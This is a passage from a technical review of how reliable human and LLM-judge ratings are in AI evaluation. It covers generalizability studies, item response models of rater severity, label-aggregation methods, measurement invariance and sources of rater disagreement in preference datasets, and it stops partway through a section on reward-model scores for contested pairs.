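Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that people's scores on practical tasks depend heavily on which tasks they get, so a dependable score takes many tasks. More raters can partly make up for fewer tasks, and vice versa. For a large writing assessment, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that reaching the target reliability took at least four prompts per task type with one rater, but only two prompts with two raters.

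Research on AI evaluation gives conflicting advice on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the better use of a fixed budget. Both findings can be right if the variances differ between tasks.

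The recommended number of raters also depends on whether the analysis accounts for the same rater judging many items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, its recommendation for one dataset and one metric rose from 40 raters to 100.

Training a reward model is a different purpose from ranking finished assistants, and a noisy label can still be useful for it because the model learns from many pairs at once. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, and found that leaving out labelers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. A label that is useful in training is not necessarily a good reference label for a benchmark.

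A high coefficient also depends on which sources of variation the designer counts as error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated LLM ratings of student writing. Repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed closely, with an alpha of about 0.93. Reliability fell to 0.74 when differences between prompts and models also counted as error. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while two prompts with each of two models raised it to 0.88. The simulation also included a bonus for long answers, which none of the reliability checks detected because all the models shared it.

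### What a reliability of 0.975 means in LLMAdBench

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people prefer to see an ad in an assistant's answer. They placed the same ad at four positions in the answers to 258 conversations. Twelve annotators compared the versions, both with and without a "Sponsored" label, and could choose either one or a tie.

To test reliability, the researchers randomly split the conversations into halves and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with ties to each half, which produced four scores per half, one for each position. They correlated the two sets of scores, applied the Spearman-Brown formula for doubling the data, and repeated the procedure for 100 random splits. For overall preference, reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

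These figures are good evidence that the same annotators would rank the four positions similarly on a new set of conversations. They don't measure the reliability of a single label, because each score summarizes hundreds of comparisons. The two halves also contain different conversations but the same twelve annotators, so any unusual taste the annotators shared would appear in both halves and raise the correlation.

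The benchmark also keeps only one label per comparison, so it can't show how often two annotators would agree. Ai and colleagues warn that their figures aren't a ceiling on human performance. Even the best model they tested, which they trained on other labels from the benchmark, matched only 51% of held-out labels with the "Sponsored" tag and 56% without it.

### Why the choice of pairs changes the reliability

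Reliability can change even when raters don't, because it also depends on how much the answers differ. If the error variance stays at 3 but the variance between answers falls from 2 to 0.5, reliability falls from 0.40 to 0.14. If the variance between answers rises to 12 instead, reliability rises to 0.80. Psychologists call the first case range restriction. *Decision System Engineering* calculates its effect on reviewers whose scores have a correlation of 0.34. After an equally reliable reviewer selects the top 10% of candidates, the correlation among those selected is 0.27. If the selection uses the average of three reviews, the correlation is 0.20.

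The same thing can happen as assistants improve. If weak answers disappear and the rest are closer in quality, raters will agree less even when they are just as careful.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested how much a reliability figure can depend on the set of answers being judged. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from checklists of ten facts, so the correct verdict on every fact was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which facts each answer contained, and 180 of its outputs were usable. Zhu calculated KR-20, a common coefficient that measures how consistently the ten checklist items rank the answers.

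KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, although the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. The 0.52 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a perfect judge would have scored about the same. The two values were this close partly by chance. If the judge's mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged about 0.47, but they tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it again.

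Zhu then simulated judges with the same error rate and changed how much the answers varied in the number of facts they contained. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when all answers had the same expected number of facts to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time on a varied set had a KR-20 of 0.457, slightly higher than the 0.451 for a judge that was wrong 10% of the time on a narrower set. The real experiment used one judge and only 13 questions, but the simulations don't depend on either.

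Comparing the judge's decisions with the known answers was more informative. The judge marked 10.4% of the facts missing from an answer as present, but only 0.1% of present facts as missing, so its main fault was leniency.

Agreement between human raters depends on the choice of pairs in the same way. Suppose raters agree on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. They will agree on 88% of the pairs in a batch that is 80% easy, and on 67% in a batch that is 20% easy. A data vendor could therefore report higher agreement by choosing easier pairs, without hiring better raters.

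To compare groups of raters fairly, a developer needs to give every group the same pairs and report how it chose those pairs. It can also include pairs where one answer is known to be better, such as a pair where the other answer contains a deliberate factual error, to measure how often raters are wrong. Having different raters label the same pair would show how much of the variation in labels comes from the raters and how much from the answers. If batches contain different pairs and each pair has only one label, a developer can't tell whether raters in one batch were more careless or had harder pairs.

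## Separating the rater from the answer: item response theory

A generalizability study can show how much raters differ overall, but it doesn't correct individual raters' scores. Item response theory offers a way to correct them. It represents each answer, rating criterion and rater with a number, and analysts estimate all the numbers together from the ratings.

### From exam questions to judged answers

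The Rasch model uses only a student's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$. The two-parameter logistic model, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, adds a discrimination $a$ for each question. In the notation of *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), student $m$ gets question $i$ right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

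Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. A student with an ability of −1 gets the sharper question right 12% of the time and the blunter one 38% of the time. For a student with an ability of 1, the rates are 88% and 62%. The sharper question is therefore harder for the weak student and easier for the strong one, which can't happen in the Rasch model. (Versions with three and four parameters also allow for lucky guesses and careless slips.)

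Raters often use a scale with several levels. Fumiko Samejima's graded response model of 1969 covers this case by giving the chance of a rating of at least $k$:

$$P(Y \ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)\big)$$

Each level $k$ has a threshold $\beta_k$, and the thresholds rise with $k$. On a four-point scale with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5, an answer of quality 0.5 has a 5% chance of getting a 1, a 22% chance of a 2, a 61% chance of a 3 and a 12% chance of a 4.

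The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, adds a term for the rater:

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives answer $n$ a rating of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the answer's quality, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from $k-1$ to $k$. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of the higher rating by about 2.7, whatever the answer or criterion.

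When people judge answers, the answer takes the examinee's place, because its quality is what the ratings should reveal:

| Setting | Examinee | Item | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam with an answer key | Student | Question | None |
| Benchmark with an answer key | Language model | Question | None |
| Rated answers | Answer | Criterion, such as coherence | Person or LLM judge |

### A severe rater and a lenient one

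Suppose raters check answers against ten equally difficult criteria and mark each one as met or not met. A severe rater checks answers A and C, and a lenient rater checks B and C:

| Answer | Criteria met, severe rater | Criteria met, lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | Not rated |
| B | Not rated | 7 of 10 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

B beats A by 7 to 5 on raw score, but the raters also disagree about C. With two levels and equal criteria, the many-facet model reduces to log-odds of $\theta - \rho$, or quality minus severity. The log-odds for C are −0.41 from the severe rater and 1.39 from the lenient one. C's quality is the same for both raters, so the difference of 1.79 must come from severity. If average severity is 0, the severe rater's severity is 0.90 and the lenient rater's is −0.90.

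A's log-odds are 0, so its quality is 0 + 0.90 = 0.90. B's log-odds are 0.85, so its quality is 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05. The model ranks A higher and predicts that a rater of average severity would mark about 7.1 criteria as met for A and 4.9 for B.

We couldn't make this correction without C. Adding 1 to A's quality and 1 to the severe rater's severity would leave every predicted rating unchanged, so we couldn't tell from the data whether A was weak or its rater was severe. *Judging Plans and Facets*, a guide to software for the many-facet model, points out that using raw scores avoids this problem only by treating all raters as equally severe. Because of this ambiguity, the software checks whether the ratings can support a single scale.

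One shared answer is enough to compute a correction, but the result is too imprecise to trust. If the ten marks are independent, A's corrected lead of 0.94 has a standard error of about 1.4. Twenty shared answers like C would reduce the standard error to about 0.96, and most of the remaining error would come from having so few marks for A and B. Raters can also be linked through a chain of colleagues who each share answers with the next, but every link adds error.

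Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five raters per answer. They warn that repeated ratings aren't enough if one group of raters scores answers that no other group sees. Many preference datasets have one label per pair, so different groups rarely judge the same answers.

### Severity in real ratings

LLM judges can differ widely in severity even when their scores correlate similarly with human scores. For *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had twelve LLM judges score 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Correlation with human scores, which ignores such differences, was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge. Switching to a newer version of a judge also shifted scores by as much as 133 points.

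Sunkavalli then calibrated the judges against essays with human scores. In the worst case, this reduced the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Disagreements about particular essays remained, because the calibration subtracts a constant from a judge's scores, which doesn't change how the judge ranks the essays.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's early RLHF study, in which 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers, on four criteria. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the trained models. After they adjusted for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than T5 and even the human-written summaries. This main result is hard to interpret, because severity matters less for rankings if every rater scores every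 system. A harsh rater then lowers all the averages together.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient or harsh raters had distorted the raw ranking. However, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled, so their severity should have largely canceled out. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, because the data could not support a joint model with a term for the source. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero point, so the new ranking may partly reflect differences between zero points. The study usefully shows how to find unusual raters, such as one it identified who kept mostly to the middle of the scale, but it is weak evidence that the human-feedback models were better.

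A fixed human scale avoids this problem. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. They took 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each, held the comment and question estimates from the human ratings fixed, and estimated only how nine LLMs used the scale. Higher ratings mean more hateful, so a severe rater is one who is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person.

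A single severity for each LLM didn't fully describe its behavior. In 30 of the 90 combinations of LLM and question, the ratings departed significantly from what the LLM's overall severity predicted. The LLMs were especially quick to apply the general label "hate speech" but generally slow to report dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide. Subtracting one number from all of an LLM's ratings would therefore leave errors in both directions. Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings fell by a factor of 1.84.

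### Which answers remain hard to judge

After fitting the model, analysts can look at the ratings it predicts poorly. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, did this for SummEval's 1,600 summaries. They fitted one many-facet model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 open-weight LLMs with up to 14 billion parameters. The two models' quality estimates correlated at 0.37.

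Cong and colleagues also averaged the absolute differences between actual and predicted ratings for each summary and criterion. This average, which they call residual hardness, had a correlation of only 0.15 between people and LLMs. Some of that weakness is probably noise, which they don't correct for, since an average over a few raters' errors is unreliable.

The differences between criteria are stronger evidence, because each one draws on 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group. For factual consistency, 75% of cases were hard for LLMs and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. LLMs may find it difficult to check claims against an article, but the statistical model could also produce this result, because it gives each judge one severity for all criteria. If a judge were harsh only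 about consistency, the model's errors would be large there too.

### One judge, four versions of a prompt

An analyst can also use item response theory to examine a single LLM judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on summaries, dialogues, assistant answers and images. Each judge scored the same material with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The graded response model treats the prompt versions as items. They share one quality estimate per answer, but each has its own discrimination and thresholds.

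Choi and colleagues report two main figures for a judge. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of estimated quality within each rating level changes between prompts, and they accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability applies classical reliability to the model's quality estimates. It divides the variance of those estimates across answers by the sum of that variance and the average error variance of an estimate, and they accept values of at least 0.70.

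No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o did well when rating the relevance of summaries, with a consistency of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.92. But four of the seven judges scored below 0.70 on the factual consistency of summaries, and all seven scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a dialogue was understandable.

Those low figures may have causes other than poor judges. Zhu's experiment showed that even a perfect judge can have low reliability if the answers vary little. The understandability scale also had only two levels, which limits how finely it can separate dialogues. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 without any change to the model.

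High figures can also mislead, because the graded response model assumes that the four ratings are independent once an answer's quality is known. A judge given four nearly identical prompts will probably misread an answer the same way each time, and the model will treat the repeated error as evidence about quality.

### What changes with pairwise choices

When a rater chooses between two answers, her severity $\rho_j$ cancels out. If she values answer A at $\theta_A - \rho_j$ and answer B at $\theta_B - \rho_j$, the difference is $\theta_A - \theta_B$ however harsh she is. This is an advantage of pairwise labels, but it covers only harshness that applies equally to both answers. If a rater is harsher on long answers, her choices will still be biased against them.

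Position bias and differences in consistency also remain. A model with both would be

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ picks A}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j(s_A - s_B) + \gamma_j x\big)$$

where $x$ is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, $\gamma_j$ is the rater's leaning to the left, and $\alpha_j$ is her consistency. Suppose A's score is 1 point higher, $\alpha_j$ is 1 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.5. She picks A 82% of the time on the left and 62% on the right. With random placement, the average is 72%, close to the 73% she would reach without any bias.

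Random placement doesn't correct for differences in how consistent raters are. If the true gap between answers A and B is 1, a rater with an $\alpha_j$ of 0.2 picks A only 55% of the time. A reward model that ignores who gave the labels would learn a gap of 0.2 from her labels and a gap of 1 from those of a rater whose $\alpha_j$ is 1.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimates $\alpha_j$ for each rater together with the reward model, without a term for position. $\alpha_j$ can be negative, so the labels of a rater who consistently picks the worse option count in reverse. Raters don't have to label the same pairs, because one reward model scores everything. However, the proof that the scores can be recovered still requires the raters' comparisons to overlap.

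Negative values create a new ambiguity, since

$$(-\alpha_j)\big((-s_A)-(-s_B)\big) = \alpha_j(s_A - s_B)$$

Reversing every score and every rater's sign leaves the likelihood unchanged, so collecting more labels can't determine whether most raters are right and a few are reversed, or the other way round. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. In synthetic tests where this assumption held, their method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also improved training on four simulated robot-control tasks with noisy or adversarial raters.

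This method is riskier for chat answers, because a rater who consistently disagrees may have different tastes. Suppose 60 raters prefer thorough answers and 40 prefer brief ones. The model can fit both groups well by giving negative values to the 40. It would then count a vote for the thorough answer each time they chose a brief one, and the reward model would learn a strong preference for thoroughness even though the raters were split.

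### One right label for each pair

Another family of methods estimates how often each rater is right. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to combine clinicians' conflicting records of the same patients. It assumes that every case has one correct label and gives each rater a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often she reports each label when a given label is correct. For preference labels, the procedure works like this:

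1. Guess the correct label for each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's table by comparing her labels with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

This can overturn a majority. In the medicine example, suppose the two raters who chose A are right 90% of the time on other pairs, and the three who chose B are right 60% of the time. If A and B were equally likely to be correct before the votes, the odds for A are now $9^2 / 1.5^3$, or 24 to 1, so A has a 96% chance of being correct.

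The Dawid-Skene model has no term for how hard a case is, so a rater who happens to get close pairs may look inaccurate. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a term for difficulty. A rater is right with probability $\sigma(\alpha_j\beta_i)$, where $\alpha_j$ is her expertise and $\beta_i$ is positive and larger for easier cases. A rater with an expertise of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_i$ is 1 and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. Negative expertise again means she tends to choose the wrong label.

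Item response models place answers on a continuous scale, so they can represent two answers as nearly equal. Dawid-Skene and GLAD instead estimate one true category for each item and treat any label that differs from it as a mistake. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but for preferences it assumes that raters never genuinely disagree.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the Dawid-Skene approach to preference optimization. They allow three labels for each pair (A, B or a tie). They explicitly assume a latent true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary that doesn't imply one objectively correct answer. After estimating the labels, they drop the pairs they classify as ties and give less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. They report better results than standard methods.

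The formula for these weights is gentler than it may appear. A pair's weight is

$$\tilde{s}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1 - H_i}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

where $H_i$ is 0 if the raters who chose a side were unanimous and 1 if they were evenly split, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight rises with agreement. The result is never below one half, so even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues also write that their reliability scores account for difficult comparisons, but their model, like the original, has no difficulty term. A careful rater who saw many close pairs could still get a low score, and so could one whose tastes differ from the majority's.

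### Calibrating a reward model to each rater

Raj corrects for raters after training, without changing the reward model. The method, PEBS, predicts the score that rater $j$ would give an answer from the reward $\hat r$:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_j \hat r + \beta_j + \text{error}$$

The offset $\beta_j$ captures how high the rater scores in general, much like severity with the sign reversed. The slope $\alpha_j$ captures how far her scores spread. Most people give too few ratings to estimate either number well, so Raj pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of

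$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values between raters and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of her estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10, a rater's own estimate is 20, $\tau^2$ is 25 and $V_j$ is 75. Her estimate gets a weight of 0.25, and the method uses a slope of 12.5. If she gives enough ratings to reduce $V_j$ to 5, the slope rises to 18.3.

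A single line predicting ratings from reward model scores for all 1,394 PRISM raters was typically off by 25.5 points out of 100 on held-out ratings. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Most of the gain came from treating raters separately. Some of the gain would have appeared even with a useless reward model, because knowing that someone rates everything highly helps predict their next rating, whatever the answer. An improvement remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores.

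PEBS didn't change accuracy on pairs, which stayed at 68.3%. A line with a positive slope doesn't change which of two answers scores higher for a given rater, and the offset cancels in the difference, so only the predicted strength of the preference can change. That strength may still matter in training. Raj reports that reinforcement learning with uncorrected scores collapsed once the assistant had moved far enough from its starting point, while training with corrected scores didn't. But PEBS made predictions worse on two of three Llama-family reward models that Raj had trained to predict coherence.

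### Change the data or change the model

Researchers disagree about what to do when ratings don't fit the model. In the Rasch tradition, as Sachdeva and Boudol describe it, the data must fit the model, and misfit is taken as a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the construct. The reason for this requirement is invariance, which means that a comparison between two answers should not depend on which raters or criteria the analyst used. The Rasch model guarantees invariance when the data fit it. If criteria differ in discrimination, the criterion that is harder for a weak answer to meet can be the easier one for a strong answer, as in the exam example.

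Sachdeva and Boudol found misfit in the LLMs' answers to the question about violence. The thresholds were out of order, which suggests that the LLMs did not use the five response levels as steps of increasing hatefulness. Yet the LLMs' agreement on that question was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. A Rasch analyst would merge levels or rewrite the question. The comment collection's creators had already reduced the genocide question from five levels to two because people did not use all five as intended.

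Choi and colleagues take the opposite approach. They reject a Rasch-family model because it assumes that every prompt has the same discrimination, while they expect prompts to differ. The same argument applies to raters. If some are careful and others careless, a model that assumes equal discrimination will give the careless raters' labels too much weight relative to the careful raters' labels.

However, extra parameters need more data, and the estimates can fail without it. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language model benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Estimates from a preference dataset with a handful of labels per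 rater could be unreliable too. Extra parameters can also hide a problem that the developer should fix. For example, a rater with low discrimination might have misread the instructions and need them explained again.

Insisting that the data fit the model can make the labels less valid. Suppose 90% of raters reward a confident tone and 10% check the facts. The fact-checkers will fit badly, and removing them will improve the fit but make the labels a worse measure of accuracy. Misfit is most useful in a pilot study, when a developer can still question the raters and rewrite the criteria. With a finished dataset, adding parameters may be the only practical option, but the developer should check what variation they account for before using the adjusted scores.

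### Why a good fit doesn't identify the construct

In this model, $\theta$ captures whatever raises or lowers all the ratings of an answer together, after accounting for the other terms. Analysts often call it "quality", but the model doesn't establish that. As with Bradley-Terry scores, a bonus that every rater gives to long answers becomes part of $\theta$. The severity term can't remove that bonus, because severity lowers a rater's scores for long and short answers alike.

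Choi and colleagues' image results show that high reliability does not guarantee validity. The judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, the highest range in the study, but their individual ratings were almost uncorrelated with human ratings. For some image tasks, the quality estimated from the judges' ratings stayed level or fell as human scores rose. Choi and colleagues call this a validity gap and suggest that the judges and people were evaluating different things. Noise in the human ratings could also have contributed.

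A single latent variable can fit well because of a rater artifact. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that one factor accounted well for ratings of coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, even though a summary can read smoothly and still be false. These properties may have gone together in the summaries they studied, or raters may have let one impression influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Both explanations are compatible with a good fit, but changing how the ratings are collected can help distinguish them. Sunkavalli found that asking LLM judges to score each criterion in a separate call halved the halo in their essay ratings.

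Pooling raters can also change what a quality score measures. In the study by Cong and colleagues, the model of human ratings combined SummEval's experts and crowdworkers and passed the usual checks, with a reliability of 0.86. Yet Narayanan had found that the two panels' average coherence ratings were almost unrelated. Cong and colleagues found that quality estimates from the seven largest LLM judges correlated at 0.41 with estimates from all eight people, but at 0.69 with estimates from the experts alone. The summaries and LLM ratings were the same in both comparisons, so what the human "quality" score measured depended on the panel. The model can adjust for crowdworkers being harsher or more lenient than experts, but not for crowdworkers judging something different.

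## When raters understand the criterion differently

Raters can also disagree because they are judging different things, even when none of them is harsh, careless or inconsistent. Suppose a man has just learned that he has diabetes and asks an assistant what to eat. Answer A lists suitable foods and portion sizes. Answer B acknowledges that the news is hard and suggests one small change for this week. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks A, while one who takes it to mean supportive picks B. Each would make the same choice again next month, so their test-retest reliability would be perfect.

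When raters interpret a criterion differently, the answer that scores higher in their pooled choices depends on which interpretation is more common among the raters the vendor recruited. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend detecting this by comparing how groups of raters answer several related questions, or by asking raters what they thought the criterion meant.

### Measurement invariance

A question has measurement invariance if people with the same standing on the construct have the same chance of giving each response, whatever group they belong to. Researchers usually test this with factor analysis, which explains the ratings on several questions by a small number of latent variables. For rater group $g$ and question $j$, the model is

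$$y_{ij} = \nu_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is one rater's judgment of one answer, and $\theta_i$ is how informative she finds the answer. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how strongly her rating on question $j$ follows $\theta_i$, the intercept $\nu_{jg}$ is where the ratings start, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Cintron, Matthay and McCoach (2023), in *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, describe three levels of invariance, and *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* adds a fourth, strict invariance. Each level keeps the requirements of the one before it:

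| Level | What must be equal across groups | How "is this answer helpful?" could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which construct | One group's ratings follow information, the other's follow support |
| Metric | Loadings | Extra information raises one group's ratings more |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Both groups find an answer equally informative, but one rates it as less helpful |
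| Strict | Noise variance | One group's ratings vary more for unexplained reasons |

Comparing two groups' average ratings requires scalar invariance. Comparing their choices between two answers requires less, because the intercept cancels when a rater compares A with B, just as severity does. Differences in loadings or in the construct itself don't cancel.

Exact invariance is rare even for well-established questionnaires, as Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) observe in *Measurement Invariance*. Cintron and colleagues tested an eight-question depression scale on 30,215 American adults in 16 groups defined by age, gender, race and education. In some group, 24% of the loadings and 5% of the intercepts differed. The larger figure was just under the 25% that simulation studies suggest an analyst can tolerate, so they judged the groups' averages comparable. A developer who finds some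 non-invariance among raters therefore need not discard the labels, but should find out which questions cause it.

### Testing a single question

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that people from different groups respond differently to a question even though they have the same standing on the construct. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give the standard test as a logistic regression. For two groups, with $G_i$ equal to 0 or 1, it is

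$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{ij}=1) = a_j\theta_i + d_j + \delta_j G_i + \gamma_j G_i\theta_i$$

The group-by-item term $\delta_j$ shifts one group's answers to question $j$. If $\gamma_j$ is also nonzero, the size of the shift depends on $\theta$. Analysts can't observe $\theta$, so they either estimate it along with the other terms or substitute a person's total score on the other questions.

Suppose two groups of raters answer four yes-or-no questions about answer A. Both groups find it equally informative ($\theta = 1$), and every question has $a_j = 1$ and $d_j = 0$. The groups differ only on the question of whether the answer is helpful, where raters who look for support are less willing to say yes if it only informs ($\delta_j = -1.5$).

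| Question | "Yes" from raters who look for information | "Yes" from raters who look for support |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give the facts the user needs? | 73% | 73% |
| Does it cover the main points? | 73% | 73% |
| Does it answer what the user asked? | 73% | 73% |
| Is it helpful? | 73% | 38% |

If the second group had really found the answer less informative, its "yes" rate would have fallen on all four questions.

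A difference in slope is easier to miss. Suppose that $\delta_j = 0$ and $\gamma_j = -0.8$, so information has little effect on whether the second group calls an answer helpful. As $\theta$ goes from −1 to 1, the first group's "yes" rate rises from 27% to 73%, and the second group's rises from 45% to 55%. If half the answers have $\theta = -1$ and half have $\theta = 1$, both groups say "yes" 50% of the time, so comparing their averages doesn't reveal the difference in slope.

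The test is impossible with only one question. Wallin and Huang show that adding a constant $c$ to the $\theta$ of everyone in one group and subtracting $a_jc$ from each $\delta_j$ leaves every predicted response unchanged. If raters had answered only "Is it helpful?", we couldn't tell whether the 38% arose because the second group read the word differently or because it found the answer less informative. A dataset with one preference label from each rater for each pair has the same problem.

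Extra questions help only if the analyst knows that some of them work the same way in both groups. An analyst who wrongly assumed this about "Is it helpful?" would conclude that the second group found the answer 1.5 points less informative and that the other three questions were biased upwards. This explanation would fit the data as well as the correct one. One remedy is to choose the explanation with the smallest total DIF, which gives the right result here because three of the four questions work the same way in both groups. It could give the wrong result if most of the questions were biased in the same way.

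Group-by-item differences occur in judgments of AI output. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and to others. Women gave higher ratings than men on both questions, which could mean that they rate more severely in general, but the gap between the two ratings also differed significantly by gender. General severity can't explain that second difference. Women may understand harm differently, or they may have more reason to find some images harmful to themselves.

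Raters can also apply the criterion differently depending on whom the material concerns. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group.

Differences in how raters understand a criterion don't always change the ranking much. The LLMs that Sachdeva and Boudol tested used the questions about dehumanization and violence differently than people did. Yet the ranking of comments on a scale built only from LLM ratings correlated at 0.916 with the ranking on the human scale.

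### What divides raters in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined two datasets of labels on pairs of answers to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs. They could choose a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's two scores gives that rater's preference. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

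These rates alone don't show that raters want different things. Four raters who each picked the better answer 84% of the time, with independent errors, would split on about half of all pairs. The better evidence comes from reading the pairs. Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and a pair could belong to several:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
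|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

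They report that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements come from individual leanings rather than mistakes. In one underspecified request, a user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt.

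The conclusion is plausible, but the method doesn't fully support it. When three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. The researchers also inferred the causes of the raters' disagreements from the texts, without asking the raters. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, raters could disagree because they have different tastes, read "helpful" differently, or skimmed the long answer. Some might have chosen differently on another day. The table is good evidence of how contested answers differ, but weaker evidence of why raters disagreed.

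### How models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and used 500 held-out examples to test whether a small gap between two scores could identify the pairs that had sharply divided raters. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random pair on which raters agree, so guessing would give 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels reached 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label made little difference, giving 0.438 and 0.489. Two large public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. For all these models, the gaps were about as large on contested pairs as on agreed ones, or slightly larger.

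They then trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. It predicted preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models and raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. The model would still miss many contested pairs, and a high variance doesn't show why raters disagreed.

An LLM judge using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat assistants, was similarly decisive. The figures show how often it named a winner:

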